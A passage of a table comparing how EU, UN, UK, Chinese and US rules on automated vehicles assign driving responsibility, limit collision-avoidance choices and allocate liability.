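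| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (fully automated vehicles) | The car | No weighing of personal characteristics; people outside not subordinate to those inside | Left to other laws |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (Level 3) | The car, until the driver has taken over | None, but limits on swerving | Left to national law |
| UN Regulation No. 171 (Level 2) | The driver | None | Left to national law |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving systems | The car, unless a fallback user has taken over | General duty to avoid collisions | Left to national law |
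| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The car, until the user takes over or the transition period ends | None | Insurer pays first; user immune from most driving offences until then |
| China's draft traffic law | The system at Level 3, with a person on call | None reported | Apparently the carmaker while Level 3 is engaged |
| US federal and state rules | Varies by state and type of system | No federal rule | Varies by state; juries may divide responsibility |
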